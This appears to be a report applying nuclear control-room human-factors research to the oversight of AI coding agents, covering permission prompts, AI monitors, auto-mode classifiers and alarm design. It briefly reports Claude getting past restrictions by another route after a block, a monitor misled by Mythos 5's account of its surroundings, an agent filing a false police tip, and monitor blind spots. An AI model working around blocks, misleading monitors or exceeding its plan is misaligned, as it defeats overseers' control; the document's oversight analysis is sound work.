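Jamieson and Skraaning filtered the records in stages to find cases. They picked out unusually low scores for situation awareness and task performance, and checked them against video, simulator logs and crew interviews. During the sessions, a process expert had also pressed one button whenever a crew seemed to fall out of the loop and another when it recovered. The search produced 17 probable episodes. After experts examined these in detail, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the loss of performance they had expected was absent.

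The experiment is weaker evidence than it sounds. It varied the displays, the staffing, the complexity of the scenarios and how much information crews got about the automation, but Jamieson and Skraaning describe no condition with less automation. The crews coped, but they might have coped better with more to do. The outcome also depended on experts deciding, case by case, which poor performances counted.

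### Trying to put a level on real work

The second study, from 1998, used six realistic scenarios. Two process experts and a nuclear engineer had classified each one as high or low in automation and high or low in complexity. The original researchers deliberately let automation vary with the scenario because they believed the two were inseparable in a real plant. This made the results hard to interpret, and Jamieson and Skraaning's reanalysis was ambiguous.

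Jamieson and Skraaning then tried to check the experts' classification by calculation. A plant has many kinds of automatic device. Controllers hold a temperature or pressure steady, interlocks block actions that would be dangerous at that moment, protections stop critical values from passing a limit, and programs switch groups of components on or off in sequence. For each scenario, the researchers knew how many devices were involved, how long they were active, and how often operators did automated tasks by hand. They tried formulas based on the number of activities, on their duration, on both together, and on each kind of device separately. The results varied so widely that they could give a scenario almost any level by choosing a different formula, and they could not reproduce the experts' classification.

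Other industries have also had trouble using levels of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, quote a report to the US aviation regulator on airlines that had written strict levels into their policies. Several dropped them after some experience, because pilots can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other functions in any combination, and these combinations can't be ranked from least to most automated. At a 2014 workshop on automating oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone present found the levels useful, and nobody said yes.

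A single level of automation also describes AI agents poorly. Suppose an agent edits files freely, asks before deleting one, and can read a customer database but not change it. An overseer couldn't work out those permissions from the label "level 3". It is better to record, for each failure on the list, who notices it, who works out the cause, who decides what to do and who does it.

### Two experiments on automated procedures

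The other two studies, both from 2002, deliberately varied how much they automated the procedures that guide a crew step by step through a task. A procedure can stay on paper, or a computer can display it, fetch the readings each step refers to, check whether a step's conditions are met and, in the most automated versions, carry out a series of steps on command.

The first experiment used a simulator belonging to the French power company EDF. Participants did routine work more efficiently with automated procedures, as the lumberjack model predicts, but their failure handling, situation awareness and workload did not change. Jamieson and Skraaning list several possible reasons for these null results. Most participants were engineers rather than licensed operators, they worked alone, and they did not have to use the procedure system. The sample was also very small.

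The second experiment was more realistic and has attracted most of the argument. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) published it separately in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. Eight licensed crews worked through procedures for testing the plant's pressure-relief system in Halden's full-scope simulator, once without computer support and once with each of three degrees of it. In each scenario a valve failed to close, as one did at Three Mile Island.

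| Measure | First experiment | Second experiment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Routine performance | Better with more automation, F(2,10) = 6.80 | Not measured |
| Handling of failures | No effect | No effect |
| Situation awareness | No effect | Higher with more automation, F(3,63) = 2.68, p = 0.05 |
| Workload | No effect | No effect |
| Operators' ratings of working with the automation | Not reported | Worse with more automation, F(3,63) = 14.69 |
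| Operators' ratings of out-of-the-loop difficulty | Not reported | More difficulty with more automation, F(3,63) = 5.12 |

F compares the differences between conditions with the random variation within them, so a larger value is stronger evidence of a real difference. The second experiment appears to contradict the model's predictions about awareness, workload and failures. Awareness rose when the model predicts it should fall, and the upward trend was large (partial eta squared = 0.30). Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers should be cautious about applying the lumberjack model to complex work. But the last two rows, which come from the operators themselves, support the model.

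### Simulations of nuclear plants with other results

Qing, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of Automation for Emergency Operating Procedures on Human Performance*, found a drawback of automation in a similar setting. They recruited 20 students of nuclear engineering and related subjects, none of whom had operated a plant. After three hours of training and at least three practice runs, each student dealt with a simulated leak in a steam generator tube three times, using paper procedures, the same procedures on a screen with links between them, and computer-based procedures that automatically brought up the readings and controls for each step. At a random moment, the researchers froze the simulation for three minutes and asked the student what state the plant was in and what it would do next.

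Students performed best and reported the lowest mental load with the computer-based procedures. But they also knew less about the plant, and the share of questions they answered correctly was about 17 percentage points lower than with paper. They noticed less and were worse at predicting what would happen, but their understanding of what the readings meant did not change significantly. Qing and colleagues suggest that the procedures had little effect on this understanding because it came from the students' general training.

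Students using computer-based procedures probably lost awareness because they could do most of their work on one of the simulator's four screens. Qing and colleagues think they stopped looking at the other three. If so, awareness fell even though the computer was only fetching and displaying information, a kind of automation that the meta-analysis suggests is safe. Lower awareness is a reason to expect a poor response when automation fails, but the experiment didn't test this because the automation never failed.

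*Evaluation of operators' performance for automation design* (Lin, Yenn and Yang, 2009) had earlier compared automatic and semi-automatic control in a simulated nuclear plant. Mental demand was lower with automatic control, and situation awareness was about the same in both modes. But participants found the automatic mode frustrating, and they were evenly split on which mode they preferred for coming up with options and choosing between them. Lin and colleagues recommended keeping people involved in those two steps. This is consistent with the lumberjack model, but they found no loss of awareness under automatic control that would justify the recommendation.

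### What the critics objected to

In their reply, Wickens and colleagues raised five objections to the second Halden experiment.

One objection is that the experiment tested the wrong kind of failure. The valve stuck, but the procedure system kept working. A tool that helps people manage faults should make them better at it, so finding no harm from more of the tool is little evidence about what happens when the tool itself gives bad advice or none at all. This objection describes the experiment fairly, and Jamieson and Skraaning's classification, which counts systemic failures as automation failures, was partly a response to it. Both kinds of failure matter to someone overseeing AI agents. The stuck valve resembles an agent misbehaving while the AI monitor works properly. The experiment did not test the equivalent of the monitor itself missing something.

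Another objection is to how situation awareness was measured. After each scenario, operators judged how important various plant readings were. As Wickens and colleagues point out, an operator can know that the state of a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. The crew may also have worked out what happened by the end of a scenario, even if they were lost partway through. Jamieson and Skraaning defend the questionnaire, arguing that it picked up differences between scenarios and worked well in another Halden experiment. Those results show that it measures something, but not necessarily what an operator knew when the valve stuck, so the rise in situation awareness should be given little weight.

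The third objection is that Jamieson and Skraaning played down the operators' ratings because objective performance had not changed. Wickens and colleagues think these ratings were the measure closest to the research question. It would be odd to disregard licensed professionals who say a tool makes it harder to stay on top of a procedure, even though operators can be wrong about their own performance.

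The experiment also had only eight crews, which gives eight performance scores per condition, enough to reveal only a large difference. Samples of this size are normal in the field. Converse (1995), a study for the US regulator, also used eight teams, of two operators each, to compare paper and computerized procedures. Repetition is another problem, because a crew that has just dealt with one stuck valve will be looking for the next, and the first failure is usually the one people miss. Finally, the experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could test for only one half of the trade-off.

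In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each point and did not soften their conclusion. They suspect that any lumberjack effect outside the laboratory is trivially small. Wickens and colleagues consider it an open question whether the model holds for professionals, and they want more experiments like the ones at Halden.

### Whether to keep the idea of levels

Jamieson and Skraaning had a related exchange with David Kaber, a human-factors researcher who had worked with Endsley on several early experiments. By Jamieson and Skraaning's account, Kaber accepts that results on levels of automation are inconsistent, and wants finer levels and better data. Until then he would keep the existing frameworks, because they are handy and researchers have nothing better to offer designers. He warned against discarding what is valuable in the approach along with its flaws, and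 they replied that the approach was already 65 years old.

Kaber takes the inconsistency to mean that the measurements are too coarse and thinks the concept is sound, but Jamieson and Skraaning think the concept itself is faulty, so finer measurement won't help. Their main evidence is a table of the four experiments in the meta-analysis that did not use students, plus their own. In these studies, automation had no consistent effect on routine performance, and none recorded a loss of awareness or worse performance after a breakdown.

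That table has the same weakness as the Halden experiment, since it counts small studies that found no effect as evidence that there is none. One of them had six participants and another had three in each condition. Only two of the four studies tested people in the job they were trained for, air traffic controllers in one and airline pilots in the other. The table's only entry for the study of airline pilots shows better routine performance. Yet the text of the meta-analysis cites that study as an example of the full trade-off, with better routine performance but worse performance when the automation failed. So professionals in a full-scope simulator showed the effect in at least one experiment.

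### Weak tests or skilled operators

The nuclear experiments may have been too small and indirect to detect an effect that is there. Or the effect may exist mostly in laboratories, because professionals compensate for it. Licensed operators know the plant well, work in crews and follow procedures that require checks, and any of these could protect them when a tool takes over part of the job.

The operators' ratings slightly favour a mixture of the two. Crews reported more trouble with more automation but handled the faults equally well, as one would expect if they noticed the problem and worked around it. But with eight crews, the study could also have missed a modest drop in performance. The meta-analysis found no sign that expertise reduced the effect, but it included only three studies with experts, too few to settle the question.

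The choice between these readings matters less for overseers of AI agents than for reactor operators. If experts are protected, their protection comes from training, colleagues and procedures that most overseers of agents don't have. A software developer supervising an agent alone is more like a student in a laboratory experiment than a licensed crew at Halden, so it is safer to plan for the lumberjack effect in that case, even if it turns out to be small in control rooms.

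That is not an argument for automating as little as possible. The routine benefit is the best-supported finding in this literature, and a cost that appears only when automation fails has to be multiplied by how often that happens. More automation pays if

(1 − p) × G > p × L

where p is the share of cases in which the automation fails, G is the gain in each routine case and L is the extra loss in each failure. If the automation fails once in 1,000 cases, the extra loss has to be about 1,000 times the routine gain before it cancels the benefit. A mistake in formatting a report comes nowhere near that. Deleting a customer's records easily could.

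### Handing over the monitoring itself

An AI monitor may reduce an overseer's awareness, even though it only gathers and analyses information and leaves the response to a person, which the meta-analysis seems to class as safe. The students in Qing and colleagues' experiment lost awareness when a computer chose what to show them, and an AI monitor makes the same kind of choice when it decides which sessions an overseer sees. The monitor also takes over some of the reading of the agent's work, which was the overseer's only remaining active task because the agent already chooses and carries out the actions.

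Failures of an AI monitor are also harder to notice than most of those in the experiments. In a typical laboratory study, participants knew when the automation had failed because they had to take the task back. When an AI monitor misses a harmful action, its output looks the same as if there had been no harmful action to report.

Control-room designers are considering a similar step. *NuHF-Claw* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a group of AI agents to support operators in digital control rooms. One matches the emergency procedures to the screens and controls they refer to. Another runs a computer model of human thinking to predict how long the operator will take and where they might get confused. A third uses a language model to estimate the chance of human error. If the calculated risk is above a threshold, the system can only make suggestions and must wait for the operator's approval.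 Xiao and colleagues tested the system on a gas-cooled reactor simulator and report that it anticipated problems caused by the interface and held back unsafe recommendations.

The approval step keeps the final decision with a person. But by then the system has identified the event, found the relevant procedure and suggested what to do, so the operator is checking an answer instead of working one out. Endsley and Kiris would expect the operator's awareness to suffer here. The approval step also relies on a simulated operator, and a real one who has stopped paying attention may not behave like the simulation.

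A rough calculation with invented figures shows what an overseer gains and loses with an AI monitor. Suppose a company's agents run 1,000 sessions a week and 10 of them are harmful. Without a monitor, overseers read 200 sessions chosen at random and recognize 80 percent of the harmful ones they read. With a monitor, which flags 70 percent of harmful sessions, overseers correctly confirm 90 percent of those flags. In their remaining time, they read a tenth of the unflagged sessions. Almost all of these are fine, so the overseers' attention slips and they recognize only 40 percent of the harmful ones they read.

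| | Without a monitor | With a monitor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of catching an average harmful session | 0.2 × 0.8 = 16% | (0.7 × 0.9) + (0.3 × 0.1 × 0.4) = 64% |
| Harmful sessions caught per week | 1.6 | 6.4 |
| Chance of catching a kind of harm the monitor never flags | 0.2 × 0.8 = 16% | 0.1 × 0.4 = 4% |

The company catches four times as much harm with the monitor and should keep it. But its chance of catching harm that the monitor misses has fallen by three-quarters. Reading fewer unflagged sessions halved that chance, and reading them less carefully halved it again.

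The monitor that accepted Mythos 5's account of its surroundings had a blind spot of this kind. A company that knows of such a weakness can have its overseers read the sessions it is likely to affect, instead of choosing sessions at random. It can also have overseers write down their own judgement of a session before they see the monitor's. This takes longer than checking a verdict, but it involves the active work that keeps people aware of what is going on, according to Endsley and Kiris.

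## Choosing between approving actions and stepping in by exception

Once it is clear how much of the work an AI agent will do, someone has to decide whether a person approves each action first (management by consent) or steps in only when something looks wrong (management by exception). Management by consent improves safety only if people read what they approve. In a test with more than 1,000 people, most approved a dangerous command.

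### Consent and exception in a nuclear emergency

Two 2025 publications compare these arrangements on a computer-based emergency procedure for a nuclear plant: the NRC report *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*, by Watkins, Grasso and colleagues, and *Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure*, a paper in the journal *Safety*. They describe the same experiment, so they count as one study of 45 people. Their workload averages match to the second decimal place, as do the correlations between different measures of trust.

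The participants were students at the University of Central Florida who had never operated a nuclear plant. Each played a reactor operator working through a procedure for the loss of all alternating-current power, once under consent and once under exception. The procedure had 25 steps: 17 checks of an instrument or control, four periods of watching a gauge for changes, and four control actions. The computer gave an answer for every step. Under consent, the student had to endorse or override each answer. Under exception, the computer carried on unless the student overrode it within a set time. The computer was wrong on two of the 17 checks, and the students knew it was highly reliable but not perfect. They also had to monitor 12 other gauges and tap any that fell below 20 percent.

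| Measure | Consent | Exception | Significant difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overall workload (0–100) | 22.2 | 25.4 | No |
| Time pressure (0–100) | 19.1 | 28.1 | Yes |
| Workload rated during the checks (1–5) | 1.41 | 1.76 | Yes, for the three kinds of step combined |
| Average response time | 8.8 seconds | 7.3 seconds | Yes |
| Response time on the 12 extra gauges | 12.5 seconds | 10.1 seconds | Yes in the *Safety* paper, no in the NRC report |
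| Changes caught on the 12 extra gauges | 59% | 65% | No |
| Trust in the automation (12–84) | Mid-50s | Mid-50s | No |

Students worked faster when they stepped in by exception than when they approved actions, but they felt more hurried. Watkins and colleagues suggest this was because the students had to keep track of how long they had left to override. If so, a prompt that counts down before an agent acts would put similar pressure on its user. Brain-activity and heart-rate measures also pointed to a higher workload when students stepped in by exception, though they rated their workload as low in both modes.

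An overseer needs to know whether students caught more of the computer's two mistakes by approving each step or by stepping in. The experiment doesn't show this, because the researchers measured performance on the procedure only by speed.

A second experiment in the NRC report comes closer. It tested 31 students, using only management by consent, and the computer gave six wrong answers in each run of 45 steps. On 20 of those steps, the computer proposed a rate for changing the plant's power, and the student had to reject any rate above 50 megawatts per minute. Two of the 20 proposed rates were above that limit. Students decided correctly 97.3 percent of the time, or on about 19.5 of the 20 steps. Only 18 of the proposals were good, so even if students approved all of them, they must have rejected an average of at least 1.5 of the two bad ones, or about 73 percent. By the same calculation,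 they rejected at least half of the wrong answers on the instrument checks.

That is respectable for beginners, but the students knew to expect mistakes and encountered one about every eight steps. Someone approving an AI agent's actions may not encounter a dangerous one for weeks.

### Approval rates and catch rates

For a long time, Claude Code asked users to approve its actions. By default, it asked before every file change and every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 percent of these prompts. In August 2026, Anthropic gave a figure of 97 percent in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

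Such figures alone don't prove that nobody reads the prompts, though people often cite them as proof and their conclusion may be right. An agent that almost always proposes sensible actions should get almost all of them approved, even if someone reads every prompt.

In a hypothetical example, a developer gets 200 prompts a day, ten of them for bad proposals. Reviewing each prompt for 20 seconds takes the developer about 67 minutes. A second developer gets the same prompts but glances at each for two seconds and rejects a few because they look unfamiliar.

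| | Careful reader | Quick clicker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time spent | 67 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Bad proposals rejected | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Good proposals rejected | 5 of 190 | 13 of 190 |
| Approval rate | 93% | 93% |
| Catch rate | 90% | 10% |

More than 7 percent of the proposals would have to be bad for a 93 percent approval rate to prove that users are missing some bad ones. If 20 percent were bad, users could have caught at most 35 percent of them. But nobody knows what share of real proposals is bad. To find out what share of bad actions users catch, a researcher has to show them actions already known to be bad and count how many they reject.

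Anthropic tested how often people reject dangerous commands in permission prompts, using 1,053 paid professional testers hired through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, rejected it. They rejected about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5 percent of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Some of that drop might reflect differences between the testers who reached 50 prompts and those who didn't.

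Anthropic tested the same commands on the classifier in auto mode, a setting in which an AI system checks actions in place of the user and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. The classifier blocked 89 percent of the commands.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Having a person read every prompt as well would have raised the number of commands caught from 937 to 943.

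Anthropic makes the product that did well in this test. The testers also had nothing of their own to lose, and a developer whose own customer data is at stake may read prompts more carefully. But a developer who has clicked through prompts every day for a year may read them less carefully than someone who knows they are part of a one-off evaluation. Even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers, they would still miss more than half.

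Data from real use support the same conclusion, but less strongly. Anthropic had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Some 6.3 percent of the sessions in which users approved actions by hand contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in their tasks and how careful they were.

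In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. This moves Claude Code from management by consent towards management by exception, and an AI monitor decides which actions to stop.

### How experienced developers oversee coding agents

Management by exception depends on someone watching the agent, but Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) found in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* that developers rarely do. They interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. All of them used coding agents at work at least weekly, most used them daily, and 13 had at least seven years of programming experience.

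The developers did much of their oversight before the agent started. They wrote standing instructions, listed things the agent must never delete, and worked out a plan with it, often breaking a large task into pieces small enough to test separately. Most did not make a point of reading the agent's reasoning as it worked. A few noticed trouble through indirect signs, such as a run that took unusually long. One developer found that stepping in to correct an agent on the wrong track did not help it recover, and preferred to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

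Developers did most of their checking at the end, and they took shortcuts there too. They treated the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, and skimmed summaries. They tended to trust the agent when it used a library or language they didn't know. Some were much stricter. One read and approved every line because colleagues would rely on someone knowing exactly how the code worked.

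Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and the interviews relied on the developers' own accounts of their habits. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that live monitoring was rare because the tasks were small and quickly finished. Agents now run for hours, which makes it riskier to leave all the checking to the end. For developers like these, management by exception means reviewing the work afterward unless something alerts them while the agent is still running.

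### Attention as a limited resource

If each prompt uses up some of the reviewer's attention, asking about everything could be less safe than asking about less. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explores this with a simulation. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action at first, and begins to tire after C prompts. From then on, each prompt lowers the chance of catching a dangerous action by 2 percentage points, down to a minimum of 20 percent:

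chance of catching prompt n = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

A reviewer who tires after 25 prompts reaches the minimum at the 65th. Turan ran the model on 125 actions that a coding agent might take. Fixed rules gave the clear cases a risk score, and a language model scored the rest. Any action that scored at or above a chosen threshold went to the reviewer.

| Prompts before the reviewer tires | Safest share of actions to ask about | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Dangerous actions missed when asking about everything |
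| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan acknowledges that the result follows from the assumed fatigue curve, which was not measured in people. The percentages also don't indicate how often a real agent should ask for approval, because Turan deliberately chose hard cases, and 83 of the 125 actions needed approval or blocking. Real work consists mostly of harmless actions, so the best share to ask about is probably far lower.

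The simulation's assumption about fresh reviewers is also optimistic. Anthropic's testers caught only about 17 percent of dangerous commands even early in a session. If those testers are typical, giving people fewer prompts would prevent the later decline but still leave most dangerous commands unnoticed. People also need a reason to look closely at the prompts that remain.

Turan also tested whether reviewers would agree on which actions are risky. Three personas played by a language model sorted the 125 actions into safe, needing approval and forbidden. Their agreement was 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because the reviewers were simulated, the score is weak evidence about people, but the way they disagreed is plausible. The pragmatic persona called 87 actions safe, and the cautious one only 45. Two colleagues could differ just as much, so a company should write down which actions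 need approval instead of leaving it to whoever is on duty.

### Asking less often, about actions that matter more

The obvious way to cut prompts is to rank actions by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could undo them.

| | Easy to undo | Hard to undo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Little harm | Let the agent act | Let the agent act and keep a record |
| Serious harm | Have an AI monitor check first, and review the result soon afterwards | Ask a person, or forbid the action |

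In the example above, perhaps ten of the developer's 200 daily prompts belong in the bottom right corner. Spending two minutes on each would take 20 minutes, less than a third of the original 67, and the developer would have six times as long for each decision.

Auto mode follows a similar ranking. As Anthropic describes it, reading and searching files needs no check, because neither changes anything. Edits inside the project folder also go ahead, since version control keeps the old copies. Almost everything else, including shell commands and access to outside services, goes to the classifier. A fast first stage flags anything doubtful, and a slower second stage reasons about the flagged actions. In tests on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the two stages together blocked 0.4 percent of harmless actions. At that rate, a developer whose agent takes 200 actions a day would see about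 one mistaken block daily.

The classifier did worse on real mistakes than on the commands planted in the tester study. It missed 17 percent of 52 cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an Anthropic employee wanted. These cases are harder because the same command may be acceptable if the user asked for it. Anthropic says auto mode should not replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

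Another weakness is that after a block, the agent looks for a safer way to do the task, and the user hears about the block only if the agent asks, or after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic instructs the agent not to work around the block. But in the cases disclosed in October 2026, Claude got past restrictions by finding another route after a refusal, so overseers should check what an agent did after each block, even if the session ended well.

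Users seem to want fewer, better-chosen interruptions. *Hedwig* (2026) reports a survey of 21 people, nearly all experienced engineers who used coding agents every week. Eleven preferred check-ins at key milestones, and two wanted to hear from the agent only when something risky or unexpected happened.

### Approving plans

A person can also approve the agent's plan before it starts. Anthropic reports that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code presents, but only 3 percent of individual permission requests. Users evidently give plans more thought. A plan also shows the purpose of the work, which is hard to judge from individual commands.

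However, a rejection rate, high or low, does not show how often users catch dangerous steps. Users may reject a plan because they prefer a different design or have changed their minds. Nobody planted dangerous steps in the plans to test whether users would notice them.

Approving a plan also works only if the agent follows it. An agent makes many choices that no plan mentions, and some of the worst come when the plan fails. The false police tip described earlier came from an agent that filled in a form its instructions had not covered. Plan approval therefore needs a rule that the agent must stop and ask before using a tool, account or folder that the plan did not include. A program can enforce much of this rule by checking each action against a list of what the plan allows, without relying on the agent to report its own departures.

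### Permissions learned from past decisions

A system can also learn what to allow from what the user has approved before. The simplest version is a button marked "don't ask again". Anthropic found that 62 percent of users had either clicked it for shell commands or used the mode that skips permission checks. As of June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written their own rules allowing shell commands. Many of these rules were very broad. A rule that allows any Python script, for example, allows almost anything, because a script can delete files or send data elsewhere.

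People write such rules to get rid of prompts, and the rules then apply to situations they never thought about. Auto mode ignores the broadest rules and keeps narrow ones, such as permission to run a code formatter.

More sophisticated learning has a similar problem. In most of the classifier's misses that Anthropic examined, it had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to the action, sometimes because the user had approved something similar earlier. Past approvals are also poor training data. If people approve 86 percent of dangerous commands, as Anthropic's testers did, a system trained on their decisions will learn that most dangerous commands are acceptable. Mitchell and colleagues warn that poor oversight can feed into training and make later oversight worse.

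It is safer to learn from rejections, which usually mean someone looked, and from approvals that followed a proper review. Permissions should also be narrow and expire, so that approving one deletion in March does not authorize another in June.

### Deliberate friction

Mitchell and colleagues recommend interfaces that slow users down at a few important moments. They argue that people make routine decisions with quick, automatic thinking and do not easily switch to careful thinking in the middle of a task. Instead of offering an "approve" button, the interface could ask the user to type the name of the database that the agent is about to delete.

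Control rooms already add friction by having operators repeat each instruction back before acting on it. The NRC experiment with the power changes indirectly supports asking a specific question. Students had to decide whether the proposed rate exceeded 50 megawatts per minute and then press one of two buttons, rather than simply approve or reject the rate, and they caught at least 73 percent of the bad proposals. But the rule was simple and bad proposals were common, so the wording of the question may have had little effect on that result. A proper test would give the same dangerous commands to two groups, one with an ordinary button and one with a question about what the command will do.

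Friction also has to be rare. An extra 15 seconds per prompt would add two and a half minutes a day for ten prompts but 50 minutes for 200, and at that volume people would soon type the answers as automatically as they now click.

### Whether fewer prompts leave people less informed

Prompts may be tedious, but they show the user what the agent is doing. Someone who sees every command has a chance of noticing when the agent changes direction, and may be better prepared to take over. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people who seldom have to intervene lose the ability to do it well, a worry similar to the one behind the lumberjack model. In the *Hedwig* survey, 12 of the 21 people were concerned about losing their understanding of their own code. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues had spent a long time changing a font size because an agent had written the code.

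In *Why AI Agents Still Need You*, Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues found that developers who worked actively with an agent and built on its output step by step were more successful. This supports staying involved, but only weakly supports permission prompts, because discussing a design with an agent takes thought and clicking "approve" takes almost none. Another possible explanation is that better developers tend to work more closely with their agents.

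The tester study suggests that prompts inform people less than the objection assumes. The dangerous command was on the screen, and 86 percent of testers approved it. People who miss something that obvious are unlikely to learn much detail about the work from the other prompts. But Anthropic did not test what the testers knew about the work afterwards, so even half-read prompts may help people keep track of it.

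Removing prompts also leaves more to review at the end. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode submit about 25 percent more sets of code changes. Somebody has to understand those changes without having watched the agent make them. A team that drops most of its prompts should put some of the time it saves into milestone reviews. In the example, cutting prompts from 67 minutes a day to 20 frees 47 minutes, enough for three reviews of about 15 minutes each. In each review, the developer explains in their own words what the agent changed and why, then checks that explanation against the actual changes.

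## Setting alarms and flags that people can act on

An overseer who no longer approves each action relies on alarms, or on flags from an AI monitor, to know when to look. The overseer will miss harm if there are too few of them and will miss the important ones if there are too many. Control rooms have mostly had too many. In an alarm flood, such as the one at Three Mile Island, more alarms arrive than an operator can read and act on.

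Alarm floods remained common long after that accident. *Alarm Processing Methods* (2003), a report from EPRI, the American electricity industry's research institute, describes a plant where about 125 alarms, a third of all those on the panels, came on within ten minutes of an uncomplicated shutdown. Designers had set most alarms for a plant running steadily at full power, so any large change set off alarms for conditions that were normal in the new state and needed no action. An AI monitor can produce a flood in the same way. If a company tunes it on routine coding, it may flag almost every step when an agent legitimately moves a whole database to a new server.

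### The Halden alarm experiment

Engineers can reduce the number of alarms operators face by having a computer remove those that add no useful information. O'Hara, Brown and colleagues (2000) tested this at Halden and reported the results in the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Effects of Alarm Display, Processing, and Availability on Crew Performance*. Twelve operators from the Loviisa plant in Finland worked in six crews of two, with one person on the reactor side and one on the turbine side. They averaged about ten years of control-room experience, and the simulator modelled their own plant. Each crew used each of eight alarm designs twice, once in a simple scenario and once in a complex one, for a total of 96 trials across all crews.

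The designs differed in three respects:

- **Display.** One version gave about 1,400 alarms fixed places, or tiles, across eight screens. A mixed version kept tiles for important alarms only and put the others in message lists. An integrated version placed important alarms inside diagrams of the plant, next to the same message lists.
- **Amount of reduction.** Some designs removed nothing. Moderate reduction took out nuisance alarms, such as status messages, momentary flickers and alarms from equipment that was not running, and cut the total by about 50 percent. Maximum reduction also took out redundant alarms, such as a high-level alarm when the very-high-level alarm was already on, and cut the total by about 75 percent.
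- **Treatment of the removed alarms.** Under suppression, operators saw them only on request. Otherwise they appeared silently in a separate low-priority list that was always on view.

The researchers compared the plant's readings with ideal values and had an expert score each crew against a checklist of things to notice and do. They also stopped each scenario three times, blanked the screens, and asked operators about the state of the plant and their workload.

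Every crew detected the faults and handled them well. The alarm design had no significant effect on the plant's readings, and its effects on the other measures were small and inconsistent.

| Feature | First choice of the 12 operators | Clearest difference in the measurements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Display | Mixed 8, tiles 2, integrated 2 | With tiles, the task score fell from 88 in simple scenarios to 70 in complex ones; with the mixed display it was 75 and 73 |
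| Amount of reduction | Maximum 10, moderate 2, none 0 | Task score of 76 with maximum reduction and 68 with moderate; no reduction did about as well as maximum |
| Treatment of removed alarms | Suppression 10, low-priority list 2 | With suppression, situation awareness was better early in a scenario and worse late |

O'Hara and colleagues ran many statistical tests and accepted results at p < 0.1, a looser standard than the usual 0.05, so some of these differences are probably due to chance. The dip with moderate reduction puzzled them, and it is hard to see why removing half the alarms would hurt when removing three-quarters did not. The awareness result is stronger (p < 0.01) and counts against the method operators preferred. Suppressed alarms may carry background information that matters more as an event goes on, although no other measure showed crews struggling late in a scenario.

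### What the operators said about each display

Operators liked tiles because they could recognize an alarm by its position without reading it. One operator had thought tiles old-fashioned at the start of the study but wanted them for the key alarms by the end. When very many tiles were lit, though, newly lit ones were hard to spot. Tiles also did not show when alarms had come on, in what order, or how far a reading had gone past its limit.

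Message lists gave those details, and operators used the order of alarms to work out what had started an event. When many alarms came in at once, the lists took too long to read, and most operators stopped scrolling when they got busy. They also disliked having alarms on pages they could not see. Several turned to the tiles or the plant diagrams instead.

Showing alarms inside the diagrams made it easier to connect each one with the equipment involved, but some were in detailed diagrams that nobody had open. Operators using this version also couldn't tell whether a reading was too high or too low.

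Most operators preferred suppression to the low-priority list because the list rarely held anything useful and someone might read it by mistake. But they did not want any alarm deleted. After a reactor shutdown, for example, they used the expected alarms to check that everything had happened as it should. Several worried that maximum reduction could remove something important, and one wanted it only if the logic was 100 percent correct.

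O'Hara and colleagues suggest combining all three displays. For an overseer of AI agents, that could mean a small fixed panel for the most serious kinds of flag, such as deleted data or a payment, a list showing the flags' order and details, and a mark at the relevant step in the agent's log. The fixed panel matters most when many flags arrive at once, because people then stop reading lists.

### Why performance barely changed

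O'Hara and colleagues think the small effects were real. All the designs were good, the control room offered plenty of other information, and operators changed how they gathered it. The operators' comments fit this explanation. One said that after recognizing a fault, he stopped using the alarm system and worked from the process displays.

If the explanation is right, removing alarms should help more when people have little else to go on. An earlier EPRI experiment, in which 15 licensed operators used a simulator of the alarm system alone, suggests that it does. When a screen left out the alarms that normally follow a shutdown, operators missed half as many of the unusual alarms as they did with ordinary alarm tiles. The screen differed from the tiles in other ways too, so removing alarms may not account for all of the improvement.

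Other early experiments disagree about whether alarm reduction helps people notice a second fault while they are handling a first. In a Japanese study of nine crews, a system that sorted alarms by urgency made no difference to how fast crews identified the first fault, but they found the second one sooner in three of four scenarios. In an earlier Halden study of seven crews, crews detected 81 percent of events early in a scenario but 51 percent of late ones, and removing half the alarms hardly helped. The 2000 experiment scored each crew's response as a whole, so it could have missed an improvement in noticing a second fault.

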